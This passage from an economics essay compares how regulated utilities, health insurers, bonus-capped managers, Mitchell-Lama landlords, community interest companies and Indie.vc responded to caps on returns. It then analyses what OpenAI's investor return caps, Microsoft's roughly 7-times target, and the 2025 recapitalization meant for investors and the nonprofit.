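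### The delay between price reviews

Averch and Johnson assume the cap applies at every moment, but actual prices stay fixed from one rate case to the next, often for several years. If a utility finds a way to save $10 million a year and the next review is four years away, its owners keep $40 million before customers benefit. Joskow describes the utility between reviews as close to a residual claimant on its own savings. Its incentives are then similar to those under a price cap that the regulator resets every few years.

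The delay also makes unnecessary capital less attractive. Suppose a utility has a cost of capital of 10% and an allowed return of 11%, and is considering $100 million of equipment that it doesn't need and that never wears out. If the equipment joined the capital base at once, it would earn $1 million a year above its cost forever, which is worth $10 million today. If the next review is three years away, the owners must first pay the $10 million annual cost of capital without any increase in prices. That costs them $24.9 million in present value, and the later gains are worth only $7.5 million, so they don't buy it. The purchase would be worthwhile only if the allowed return were at least 3.3 percentage points above the cost of capital.

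This protection is weaker if the commission bases prices on a forecast that already includes the planned equipment. It also depends on who chooses the date of the next review, and US utilities can usually choose when to ask for one. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that each additional year between reviews was associated with an allowed return about 0.14 percentage points higher relative to government bonds. Utilities seem to delay a review when their current return is generous and seek one sooner when it isn't. Allowed returns also rose faster after interest rates went up than they fell after rates went down.

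### Other caps that grow with the money invested

The incentive to enlarge the capital base doesn't depend on the details of rate cases. Kuosmanen and Nguyen show that a cap on a utility's total revenue creates the same incentive if the regulator calculates the cap from the company's costs and includes a return above the cost of capital. The US limit on health insurers' margins raises a related concern, because an insurer can keep more dollars if its premiums grow.

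A cap set as a multiple of the investment also rises with the amount invested. If investors put in $100 million under a 100-times cap, they can receive at most $10 billion. Another $100 million raises that limit to $20 billion, even if the firm has no use for the money. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of succeeding in ten years and would then be worth far more than all its capped claims. At a 15% cost of capital, the right to receive 100 times an extra dollar is worth 0.05 × 100 / 4.05 = $1.24 today. Investors would gain 24 cents at the residual claimant's expense on a dollar that did nothing for the firm.

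Investors can profit from putting unneeded capital into a utility if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. Under a multiple cap, they can do so only if the cap exceeds the break-even multiple and the firm, if it succeeds, is worth enough to pay the additional claims in full. With a 1% chance of success, the same right to a capped payout would be worth only 25 cents, so investors would put in the extra dollar only if the firm could do something valuable with it. Utility investors are much more likely to be paid, so an allowed return one or two percentage points above the cost of capital can be enough to attract unneeded capital.

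Utility caps and multiple caps also distort different choices. A utility's capital base includes power lines but not wages, which gives the company a reason to prefer equipment to workers. A multiple cap counts all the money investors put in, whether the firm spends it on computers or salaries, so it doesn't favour equipment. But it gives investors a reason to supply money that the firm could have borrowed or taken from its own revenue. If whoever receives the profits above the cap also controls the firm, they can prevent this by limiting how much capped money the firm raises, much as a commission can refuse to approve a power plant. That is harder when the firm needs outside money as badly as OpenAI did. A cap fixed at a total dollar amount would avoid the problem, because investors could not raise the limit by putting in more.

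## What happened where investors, insurers and managers faced caps?

A US health insurer can keep more money by paying more in medical claims, much as a utility can by owning more capital. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on claims for individual and small-employer plans, and 85% for large-employer plans. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and pays $79 in claims owes its customers $1.

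### Insurers that kept too much

An insurer that already owes refunds has little reason to hold down costs. If the insurer in the example bargains with hospitals and cuts its claims from $79 to $75, its refund rises from $1 to $5, and it still has to pay its negotiators. It loses nothing if it lets claims rise to $80.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested this with insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013. They averaged the share of premiums each insurer spent on claims over the five years before the rule, then compared insurers below the threshold with those above it. In the individual market, the first group had typically spent 71%, leaving a 29% margin where the law would allow 20%. The second group had spent 87%. The table shows how the first group changed relative to the second, after allowing for earlier trends.

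| Year | Claims as a share of premiums | Claims per person | Premiums per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% |
| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% |

The changes in premiums are too small to distinguish from zero, so these insurers complied mainly by paying more in claims. If premiums stay the same, an insurer that spends 71% of them on claims must spend about 12.7% more on claims to reach 80%, which is close to the 2013 estimate. Over the three years combined, claims spending was about 7% higher.

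Claims rose more at insurers that started further below the threshold. Each extra percentage point below it was associated with about 0.7% more claims over the three years, and 1% more by 2013. In the employer market, where insurers started closer to compliance, claims rose by only about 2%, and that estimate is imprecise. Accounts from before 2011 combined small and large employers, so they don't show exactly how far each insurer was from its cap.

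Other parts of the Affordable Care Act also raised claims at about this time, for example by letting children stay on a parent's plan until 26. Those provisions could explain the result only if they raised claims more at insurers with high margins. The effect on the spending ratio was about as large when Cicala and colleagues compared insurers within the same state and year, and when they left out nonprofits, which were exempt. Insurers could also have relabelled administrative costs as claims, but their administrative spending fell by much less than their claims rose.

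The comparison would miss any change that affected all insurers equally. It also can't show how much of the extra spending was waste. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the extra spending had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs.

Refunds fell from about $1.1 billion in 2011 to roughly a third of that in 2013, even though the cap's effect on claims was growing. An insurer that raises its spending to the threshold owes no refund, but the rule still determines how much it spends.

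### Managers who had already earned their maximum bonus

Many executive bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a minimum, then pay more as profit rises, up to a maximum. A manager can respond to this cap with bookkeeping alone, whereas higher claims cost an insurer money.

Suppose a bonus plan pays a manager 1% of any annual profit between $50 million and $100 million. The company earns $120 million this year and expects $80 million next year, so the manager's bonuses would be $500,000 and $300,000. If the manager can delay recording $20 million of profit until next year, the company reports $100 million in both years and the bonuses total $1 million instead of $800,000, even though the company's total profit is the same.

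Healy (1985), in *The effect of bonus schemes on accounting decisions*, found that executives made accounting choices that lowered reported profit when it was above the level that earned the maximum bonus. They also did so when profit was too low to earn any bonus that year, since they could save the profit for a better year. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, repeated the test and confirmed the result at the maximum but not at the minimum.

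A preference for steady profits could produce the same pattern at the maximum. Managers with this preference would hold some profit back in very good years and add some in bad ones, whether or not their bonuses were capped. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* cites a third study, also from 1995, that supported this explanation, and calls the overall evidence mixed. The finding about capped managers is the better-supported half of Healy's result, but this preference may account for part of it.

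These managers were already past the cap, so another dollar of profit added nothing to that year's bonus. The studies measure when companies reported profit, so they provide little evidence about whether managers worked less. Bonham (2019) notes in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* that firms still commonly cap bonuses despite the apparent drawbacks, which suggests that the caps don't seriously harm shareholders.

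Delaying profit helps the manager because the bonus cap resets each year. Investors under a 100-times cap on their total payments would gain nothing from delaying profit, since a dollar counts the same toward the cap whenever they receive it.

### Landlords who could leave

Some owners can escape their cap. New York's Mitchell-Lama program, which began in 1955, gave developers cheap loans and low taxes in return for housing middle-income tenants under limits on rents and profits. It also financed co-ops, whose residents own shares in the building and accept limits on the shares' resale price. After 20 years, an owner who has repaid the mortgage can leave the program, losing the tax benefits but gaining the right to charge market rents (Scofield, Combs and Barr, 2022).

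The gap between a landlord's capped and uncapped returns depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose the program allows a rent of $1,500 a month and the tax break is worth $400 a month per apartment. If the market rent is $2,500, the landlord gains $600 a month by leaving. If it is $1,800, the landlord would lose $100 a month by leaving and should stay.

Many owners left the Mitchell-Lama program. The property site CityRealty counts 93 departures among 269 state-supervised developments, mostly in the 1990s. The Real Deal's *More buildings leave Mitchell-Lama program* (2005) reported that owners had recently withdrawn as many as 26 buildings in the hope of large returns. The New York Sun's *Increasingly, Mitchell-Lama Beneficiaries Are Opting Out* described leaving as especially lucrative where land values were rising.

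These reports fit the prediction that exits follow market rents, but they don't compare how often owners left the program in expensive and cheap neighbourhoods. The age of the buildings could also explain much of the timing. *The Power of Equity* (Tarleton, 2018) dates the program's co-op subsidies to 1955–1978. Buildings from those years turned 20 between 1975 and 1998, so a wave of exits in the 1990s could partly reflect when owners were first allowed to leave.

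Prevost's *Should We Stay Affordable* cites Community Service Society figures showing that about half of the Mitchell-Lama rental housing in New York City had converted to market rates, compared with 7% of the co-ops. Co-op residents could also gain a lot from converting, because they could then sell their apartments at market prices. But according to CooperatorNews' *The Mitchell-Lama Buyout Process*, a landlord only has to give notice, while a co-op needs the votes of two-thirds of its shareholders. Before that vote, a majority must approve a feasibility study, which CityRealty says can cost more than $100,000. Residents who plan to stay also benefit less from a higher sale price than a landlord does from higher rent.

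Leaving the Mitchell-Lama program didn't always free landlords from limits on rent increases. Rental buildings from before 1974 stayed under the city's rent stabilization laws. The Habitat Group's *Mitchell-Lama Building Owner Prevented from Making Market-Rate Conversions* (2011) reports a court decision that could affect thousands of apartments in former Mitchell-Lama buildings. These owners gained less from leaving than the gap between program rents and market rents suggests.

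The right to leave also affects whether developers build. In 1959 the state cut the minimum stay to 15 years to encourage construction, though it later returned to 20. If a building earns the same income every year and the cost of capital is 10%, income after year 20 makes up 15% of the building's present value, and income after year 15 makes up 24%. A developer who can leave earlier can therefore accept a tighter cap until then.

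### Social enterprises with a loosened cap

Insurers, managers and landlords had already committed themselves when they responded. People who haven't yet invested can respond by staying away, and British community interest companies offer a chance to see whether they come back when a cap is loosened. The regulator has changed the limits twice since 2005:

| From | Yearly dividend per share | Total dividends | Interest linked to performance |
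|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bank of England base rate + 5% | 35% of profits | Base rate + 4% |
| 2010 | 20% | 35% of profits | 10% |
| October 2014 | No limit | 35% of profits | 20% |

The limits per share are percentages of the share's paid-up value, the amount its first buyer paid the company. The original limit was far below what a risky business has to offer investors. In 2009, when the base rate was 0.5%, it allowed a dividend of 5.5%. Even the 20% limit was tight. If an investor needs 15% a year, a share that pays 20% forever is worth 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 times its price, so the company must be at least 75% likely to pay the full dividend every year, and few young companies are that safe.

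Tying the cap to a share's original price also made shares hard to resell, because someone who paid £3 for a £1 share could still receive no more than 20p a year. The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) gives the example of four founders who each hold a single share. Their company makes £2,858, and the 35% limit allows £1,000 of that to be paid as dividends. If each share cost £1, each founder would receive 20p under a 20% limit and £250 without it.

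The 2010 change almost quadrupled the permitted dividend, yet the regulator found that it did not persuade more companies to issue shares. Fewer than 25% of community interest companies had shares, compared with more than 95% of ordinary companies. Very few had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had calculated it incorrectly. The regulator concluded that having two dividend limits was too complicated and that raising either one would not help.

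Of the 38 organisations and individuals who answered the questions about the caps, 22 agreed that the double limit was too cumbersome. Many of the 22 were funders, who stood to gain from looser rules. Nine respondents disagreed, including several from the co-operative sector who feared that profit-seeking investors would weaken the companies' social purpose. One fund manager said its funds had never invested in a community interest company and were very unlikely to do so under the existing limits.

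Expectations for the 2014 change were high. Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies* (2013) reported that close to 1,000 companies would dissolve that year, many blaming a lack of investment.

The available counts don't show a large increase in companies with shares after the cap was loosened. These companies made up 23% of the register in Civil Society's *20 per cent CIC cap must be scrapped, insists Stephen Lloyd*, written before the change, and 22% in November 2013. The CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2014/2015* (2015) says their number was rising and tentatively credits the looser cap, but it gives the figures as 2,020 "compared to 2317" in the previous year's final quarter, which would be a fall. Even if the report reversed the two numbers by mistake, companies with shares were still only about 22% of the register.

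The yearly totals in the CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) show a similar pattern. New registrations rose by 3% in the year of the change and 6% in the next. The first large increase, of 59%, came in 2019–20. Dissolutions, as a share of the companies on the register at the start of the year, rose from 12.7% in 2013–14 to 14.0% in 2016–17.

These totals could hide a response among the companies that the dividend limits affected. In 2013, 78% of community interest companies had no shares, and another 10% could pay dividends only to charities and similar bodies. Only about one in eight could pay private shareholders. A count of companies also doesn't show how much money each one raised. If investment did increase, a new tax relief for social investment, introduced in the same year, may be part of the reason.

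Two things probably explain the weak response. Many founders choose this kind of company because they don't want outside owners, so a limit on those owners' dividends makes little difference to them. Dividends were also still limited to 35% of profits, which is almost as tight as the cap that was removed. If outside shareholders put up all the money for a project and the company spends the other 65% of profits on its community, the project's profits must be worth about 2.9 times its cost (1 / 0.35) before dividends can repay them.

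### A venture fund that lost its investors

Indie.vc, a US venture firm, backed companies that planned to fund themselves from revenue instead of raising repeated rounds of investment. It let founders buy back its stakes, according to Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021). A right to buy back a stake for a set multiple of the investment works like a return cap, because founders will use it when the stake is worth more than the buyback price.

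Such caps are usually only a few times the investment, which is very low for a startup. Suppose founders can buy back a stake for three times the original investment after five years. At a 15% cost of capital, investors need a 67% chance of that buyback, since 1.15⁵ / 3 = 0.67. But in the Correlation Ventures data, about half to two-thirds of venture financings lost money. If returns follow a power law starting at 1 times the stake, with Othman's tail exponent of 1.3, a cap of three times the stake removes 55% of the value, while a 100-times cap removes 19%. A fund with such terms has to find companies that fail much less often than ordinary startups.

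Revenue at Indie.vc's companies rose by an average of 100% in 12 months and 300% in 24 months, according to The Hustle's *Indie.vc shut down, but its vision for venture capital lives on*. The firm's founder, Bryce Roberts, expected many of the investments to return more than five times the money within four or five years, or at least 38% a year. He was forecasting returns on his own investments, and the forecast didn't cover the whole portfolio.

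Indie.vc began inside an $85 million fund run by its parent firm, OATV. When OATV announced that its next fund would focus on the Indie.vc model, it lost about 80% of its investors and raised only $25 million. Indie.vc stopped making new investments in March 2021, after backing nearly 40 companies. ImpactAlpha's *Indie.vc prioritized ‘revenues over rounds.’ Investors balked* quotes Roberts as saying that institutional investors had not shared the firm's enthusiasm.

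Axios attributes investors' reluctance partly to what other venture funds were earning when startups seemed to become worth billions overnight. A capped stake is least attractive when investors think huge successes are common. But Indie.vc also differed from its rivals in favouring slower-growing companies, which investors might have refused to back even without a cap. The firm has since resumed investing. In *Why Indie exists*, it offers $250,000 to $2 million per company and hopes to provide the last funding a founder needs.

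### Does a tighter cap cause a larger response?

Among insurers, who all faced the same kind of rule, those further past the cap responded more. Across the five cases, people also responded more when they could act easily. A manager can delay recording profit and lose little personally, and a landlord can leave a housing program by giving notice. Co-op residents could also gain from leaving, but they needed a two-thirds vote, and the share of their housing that left was about one-seventh of the landlords' share. Community interest companies hardly responded to a much looser cap, probably because few of them wanted outside shareholders.

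The best evidence that a loose cap can leave decisions unchanged comes from insurers comfortably within the rule. The distribution of spending ratios above the threshold barely changed. Insurers already in compliance may have raised their ratios by 2.6 points more in states where some rivals were over the cap than in other states, but that estimate is not clearly different from zero.

An insurer's claims are predictable, so it can be fairly sure when it is far from its cap. About 70% of the variation in insurers' spending ratios before the rule came from lasting differences between them. Cicala and colleagues point out that an insurer that expects to comply might still respond to the cap if an unusually profitable year could take it past the limit. They add that this risk matters more for small insurers, whose claims vary more. It should matter far more for startups, whose returns are much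 harder to predict.

A better measure of a startup's distance from the cap is therefore the share of its expected value that lies above the cap. By the same measure, insurers that spent 71% of premiums on claims had a margin of 29%, and the rule removed 9 points of it, or 31%. The margin also had to cover administrative costs, so the share of profit at risk was larger. A 100-times cap that removes 19% of a startup's value is closer to the rule's effect on these insurers than to its effect on an insurer that spends 87%, which loses almost nothing.

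## What did OpenAI's return caps change?

OpenAI capped investors' returns from March 2019 until October 2025, when it exchanged their capped claims for ordinary stock. The often-cited cap of 100 times the money invested applied to the first round, but Microsoft, the largest investor, had a cap of about 7 times.

Microsoft's terms became public in May 2026 at a trial in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning a charity into a business for private gain. The evidence shows how the caps worked and gives some idea of whether they changed anyone's decisions.

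### The terms from 2019 to 2023

Investors faced other limits besides the caps. OpenAI warned them in its 2019 paperwork that its duty to its mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only board members with no financial interest could vote on payouts, so the board could withhold money long before anyone reached a cap.

A trial exhibit listed some of OpenAI's early investors. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, the university's claim had a target of $2 billion, or 100 times its $20 million investment. That was the most the university could receive, though the article treats it as the stake's current value. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation had each invested $50 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million and the trust of Paul Buchheit $3 million. If all five investors had 100-times caps, they could receive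 at most a total of $13.3 billion.

OpenAI's contracts called each holder's cap a target redemption amount. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board listed Microsoft's amount as $92 billion, on a total investment of $13 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target.

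| Holder | Contribution | Target | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $60.8 million (intellectual property) | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| All holders | | $275 billion | |

Microsoft had been investing since 2019, so its multiple is an average across those investments. OpenAI expected to offer lower caps in later rounds, so the cap on Microsoft's most recent investment may have been below 7 times. The early investors and the nonprofit, whose caps were 100 times their investment, held only about 7% of the total claims.

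Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a target. But it was also a ceiling, because the nonprofit was to receive whatever remained after OpenAI had paid all the target returns.

### Who gets paid, and when

The nonprofit would share in the first $275 billion OpenAI paid out through its own target. If OpenAI paid all holders in proportion to their targets, about 33 cents of each of those dollars would go to Microsoft and 2 cents to the nonprofit. As residual claimant, the nonprofit would receive everything after the first $275 billion.

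Only money that OpenAI pays out counts toward the targets, so a valuation above $275 billion doesn't mean OpenAI has reached the caps. A valuation is the present value of everything investors expect to receive. If OpenAI paid nothing for ten years and then $275 billion at once, that payment would be worth only $68 billion today at a 15% cost of capital.

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion when it removed the caps, but it was far from paying them that much. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, cites a projection that the company would burn $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029.

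In an outright sale, by contrast, the buyer's money would have gone to the holders immediately. If someone had paid $500 billion for OpenAI when the claims totalled $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received 6.08 + (500 − 275) = $231 billion. A stock-market listing normally raises much less cash than the company is worth, since most existing holders keep their shares.

### Targets that rose by 20% a year

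From 2025 the targets were to rise by 20% a year, on top of an adjustment for inflation. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, pointed out in court that Microsoft's $92 billion target would more than double in less than four years. If OpenAI paid nothing out for 15 years, the total would grow from $275 billion to about $4.2 trillion (275 × 1.2¹⁵ = 4,237) before adjusting for inflation. Microsoft's part would be $1.4 trillion.

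The increases made Microsoft's cap much looser. Its $13 billion can be treated as a single investment made at the start of 2023 and repaid ten years later, with a 15% cost of capital. If the target had stayed at $92 billion, Microsoft would have needed a 57% chance of receiving it in full to break even. Eight yearly increases would raise the target to $396 billion, lowering the required chance to 13%.

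As Schizer told the court, the increases in the caps reduced the nonprofit's residual claim. If a company was worth $500 billion when the claims on it totalled $275 billion, and its value then grew by 15% a year while the claims grew by 20%, the claims would equal its entire value after about 14 years. The nonprofit could then receive only its own small target, even though investors had done so well.

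### What replaced the caps

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, in which holders exchanged their old claims for new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. They all own the same kind of stock, with no cap on its value.

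The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI falls when the company sells new shares to others. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's lawyers put the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. The company was then valued at $852 billion, which suggests a stake of about 23%.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares. It gets those shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year (10^(1/15) = 1.166). Starting from $500 billion, the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it issued new shares. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price rises above the tenfold threshold, but OpenAI has not published the formula. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of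 dollars at a $5 trillion valuation.

After 15 years of increases, the old claims would have reached $4.2 trillion, not far below the point where the warrant starts to pay. Above that point, the old terms gave the nonprofit every additional dollar, while the new terms give it its share as a stockholder plus whatever the warrant adds.

The table shows what the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI paid out nothing during those 15 years and then paid out all its value at once.

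| Total paid out | Old terms | 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.02 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $4.2 trillion | $0.09 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| $5.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $26.8 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with stock than under the return caps if the payout is below $5.6 trillion. If OpenAI had paid everything out before the caps first increased, the two arrangements would have been worth the same to the nonprofit at only $363 billion. Investors who joined after the 2023 agreement would have added their own claims, which would raise both figures.

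The last row is a scenario that Obsolete derives from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be worth. Obsolete says Microsoft would have received less than 1% of the total and the nonprofit would have received most of it. This is true if Microsoft's target is $92 billion, but after 15 years of increases in that target, Microsoft would have received 4.6%.

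### How much did the nonprofit give up?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), estimates that the exchange cost the nonprofit more than $250 billion, and says one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, puts the loss at tens or hundreds of billions. The size of the loss depends heavily on how risky OpenAI was.

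Suppose OpenAI either fails and pays nothing, or succeeds and makes a single payout after ten years. With a 15% cost of capital, several combinations of payout and risk of failure are consistent with a $500 billion valuation. By then, ten cap increases would have raised the capped claims to $1.7 trillion.

| Chance of success | Payout on success | Value today of the nonprofit's old claims |
|---|---|---|
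| 100% | $2.0 trillion | $88 billion |
| 50% | $4.0 trillion | $294 billion |
| 25% | $8.1 trillion | $397 billion |
| 10% | $20.2 trillion | $459 billion |

If success were certain, the nonprofit's new $130 billion stake would have been worth more than the claims it gave up. With a 50% chance of success, it gave up $164 billion more than it received, and with a 10% chance, $329 billion more. The old claims, like a call option, are worth more when the company is riskier. These estimates somewhat overstate the losses because they leave out the warrant and the claims of investors who joined after 2023.

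On these assumptions, a loss of more than $250 billion requires a chance of success below about 29%. That is plausible for a company whose investors were betting on technology that didn't exist yet. A loss of over $500 billion is impossible at a $500 billion valuation, because the nonprofit kept stock worth $130 billion, leaving only $370 billion. A loss that large would require a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in a listing.

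Mowshowitz first thought the $500 billion excluded the nonprofit's share, but later corrected this. He also cites Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the capped claims came to about $272 billion, which Mowshowitz considered too low. The trial evidence shows that Levine's estimate was almost exactly right for the 2023 agreement, though not for claims OpenAI added later.

He dismisses the $30.9 trillion scenario as a basis for valuing the company, partly because extra profit becomes less useful as total profits grow. But he thinks most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from outcomes in which it earns more than $1 trillion.

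Microsoft's side of the exchange also suggests that the caps had removed a lot of value. Microsoft gave up a claim to $92 billion, or $110 billion after one increase, and received stock worth $135 billion. At a 15% cost of capital, the old claim would have been worth $141 billion if Microsoft had been certain to receive its full target after ten increases, and $70 billion with a 50% chance of receiving it. Some of the stock may have been payment for other concessions Microsoft made in changing the terms of its partnership.

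### Did the caps deter investors?

The caps did not stop Microsoft from investing $13 billion. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had taken risks when nobody else would and had spent heavily on computing power beyond the $13 billion. When Molo remarked that a $92 billion target was "not bad", Nadella replied that he should also write down "zero" or "negative". A target that large is reasonable if the investor has a good chance of losing everything.

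Besides a claim on profits, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 engineers in the company. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that Microsoft had invested without expecting a profit, according to KTVU. Scott had reason to play down the financial motive because Microsoft was defending a lawsuit, but access to the technology would still have made a low cap easier to accept.

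Later investors were less accommodating. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, obtained by Obsolete, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because of its governance structure. OpenAI wanted the attorney general to accept its restructuring, so it had reason to emphasize the problem. Bloomberg had reported that investors offered more money than OpenAI was seeking in its October round. Both accounts could be correct, since some investors could have declined while others offered more than enough to fill the round.

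Those who did invest despite their objections made their funding conditional on changes to OpenAI's structure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two rounds could demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. SoftBank's approval of another $22.5 billion depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reports that $20 billion of SoftBank money was at risk and that OpenAI completed the restructuring before a year-end deadline.

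These conditions are good evidence that the old structure affected investors' decisions. They are weaker evidence that the caps did, because the old structure also gave control to a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than shareholders.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control but still intended to remove the caps. SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed". This suggests that SoftBank's main objection was not to nonprofit control, since the new plan kept it.

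But the new plan also weakened the nonprofit's control. Under the old agreement, the mission took precedence over profit. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would appoint those directors instead of managing the company itself. SoftBank may have been satisfied with that change, and might have accepted the caps if OpenAI had kept them.

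Some of the plan's critics also cared more about control than the caps. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, listed the caps among the safeguards the plan would remove. But in its analysis, as quoted by Obsolete, the campaign stressed the "singular importance" of keeping a legally enforceable duty to put the charitable mission first.

### Why remove caps that nobody had reached?

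Altman explained the removal of the caps in May 2025. He wrote that a complex capped-profit structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete found this unconvincing, arguing that if OpenAI no longer expected enormous profits, the caps would have been irrelevant and investors would have had no reason to push for their removal.

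Both arguments assume that only an extraordinary success would take OpenAI past its caps. This was true of the 100-times cap in 2019, but investors who value a company at $500 billion must expect it to pay out more than $275 billion eventually. OpenAI could pay out that much as one of several successful AI companies, so strong competition would reduce the value above the caps without making them irrelevant. The caps would have mattered less if the payouts were far off, because the caps increased yearly.

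Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, suspected that the real purpose of the change was to overrule the duty to benefit humanity. He reasoned that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain" the company's ability to raise money, as quoted in Obsolete. His premise fits the first investors, but Microsoft's cap averaged 7 times, and OpenAI had said it would lower the multiple as it made progress. Zingales could still be right about the motive, since someone who wanted to weaken the nonprofit's control would have welcomed the change whatever the caps were.

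OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, justified the recapitalization in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* by saying it would allow the company to raise the capital its mission required. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but doesn't see why OpenAI had to uncap the old ones. Microsoft had already made its earlier investments, so raising its cap could not persuade it to make them.

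This is a strong objection, but Microsoft could block the restructuring, so OpenAI had to offer it something. Mowshowitz also thinks the threat of refunds was not credible, because investors who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. That valuation probably depended in part on the expectation that OpenAI would remove the caps.

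Caps also make a stock-market listing harder. Matt Levine (2025) writes in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft had rights to different amounts of OpenAI's future profits. Stock-market investors expect shares of the same class to be identical. A cap based on the original investment also makes claims hard to resell, as it did for shares in community interest companies. If Michigan had sold its claim for $1 billion when the target was $2 billion, the buyer could have received at most twice the purchase price, before any increases.

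OpenAI could have dealt with this by giving every holder a share with the same cap, but ordinary stock was simpler. It has since filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The public can't read that filing, so it can't be used to learn how OpenAI valued the old claims.

In September 2026 Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because too few investors were interested when it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Removing the caps therefore didn't ensure that OpenAI could raise as much as it wanted at the price it wanted.

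### Did the caps change how OpenAI was run?

There is much less evidence about the caps' effect on OpenAI's research, prices or safety precautions. The company grew quickly, but it might have grown faster or taken different risks without the caps, and there is no comparable uncapped company to measure it against.

Employees with capped stakes still cared about money. In November 2023, while OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that people had millions of dollars at stake and discussed how the crisis would affect the sale. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the suggestion that money had motivated the staff. The former employee also said that many feared the company would collapse without Altman, so money was not the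 only consideration.

The crisis also showed that the nonprofit could not always use its formal control. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who left. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board, according to Luciano-Adams. Altman returned within days. The nonprofit was the residual claimant and formally controlled OpenAI, so the investors' caps need not have weakened the drive for profit. However, investors and employees with capped stakes could force the nonprofit to reverse its decisions.

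Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit received about 2 cents of each dollar until OpenAI had paid every target, and the whole dollar after that. If it had wanted money above all, it would therefore have favoured gambles with a small chance of an enormous payout. The Foundation now gains about as much from each extra dollar in a modest success as in a huge one, until the warrant starts to pay. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor presents this as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to spend on philanthropy whenever the company does better. But investors and employees now also profit from outcomes above their old caps, so they have more reason to pursue those outcomes.

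### The dispute at the trial

Schizer argued that the 2023 agreement had treated the nonprofit unfairly. The nonprofit would receive 2.22% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft would receive about 15 times as much, and he asked whether Microsoft's contribution could be worth that much more. His comparison leaves out the nonprofit's residual claim, which was potentially far more valuable than its target. In the example of a $500 billion sale, the nonprofit would have received 46% of the money.

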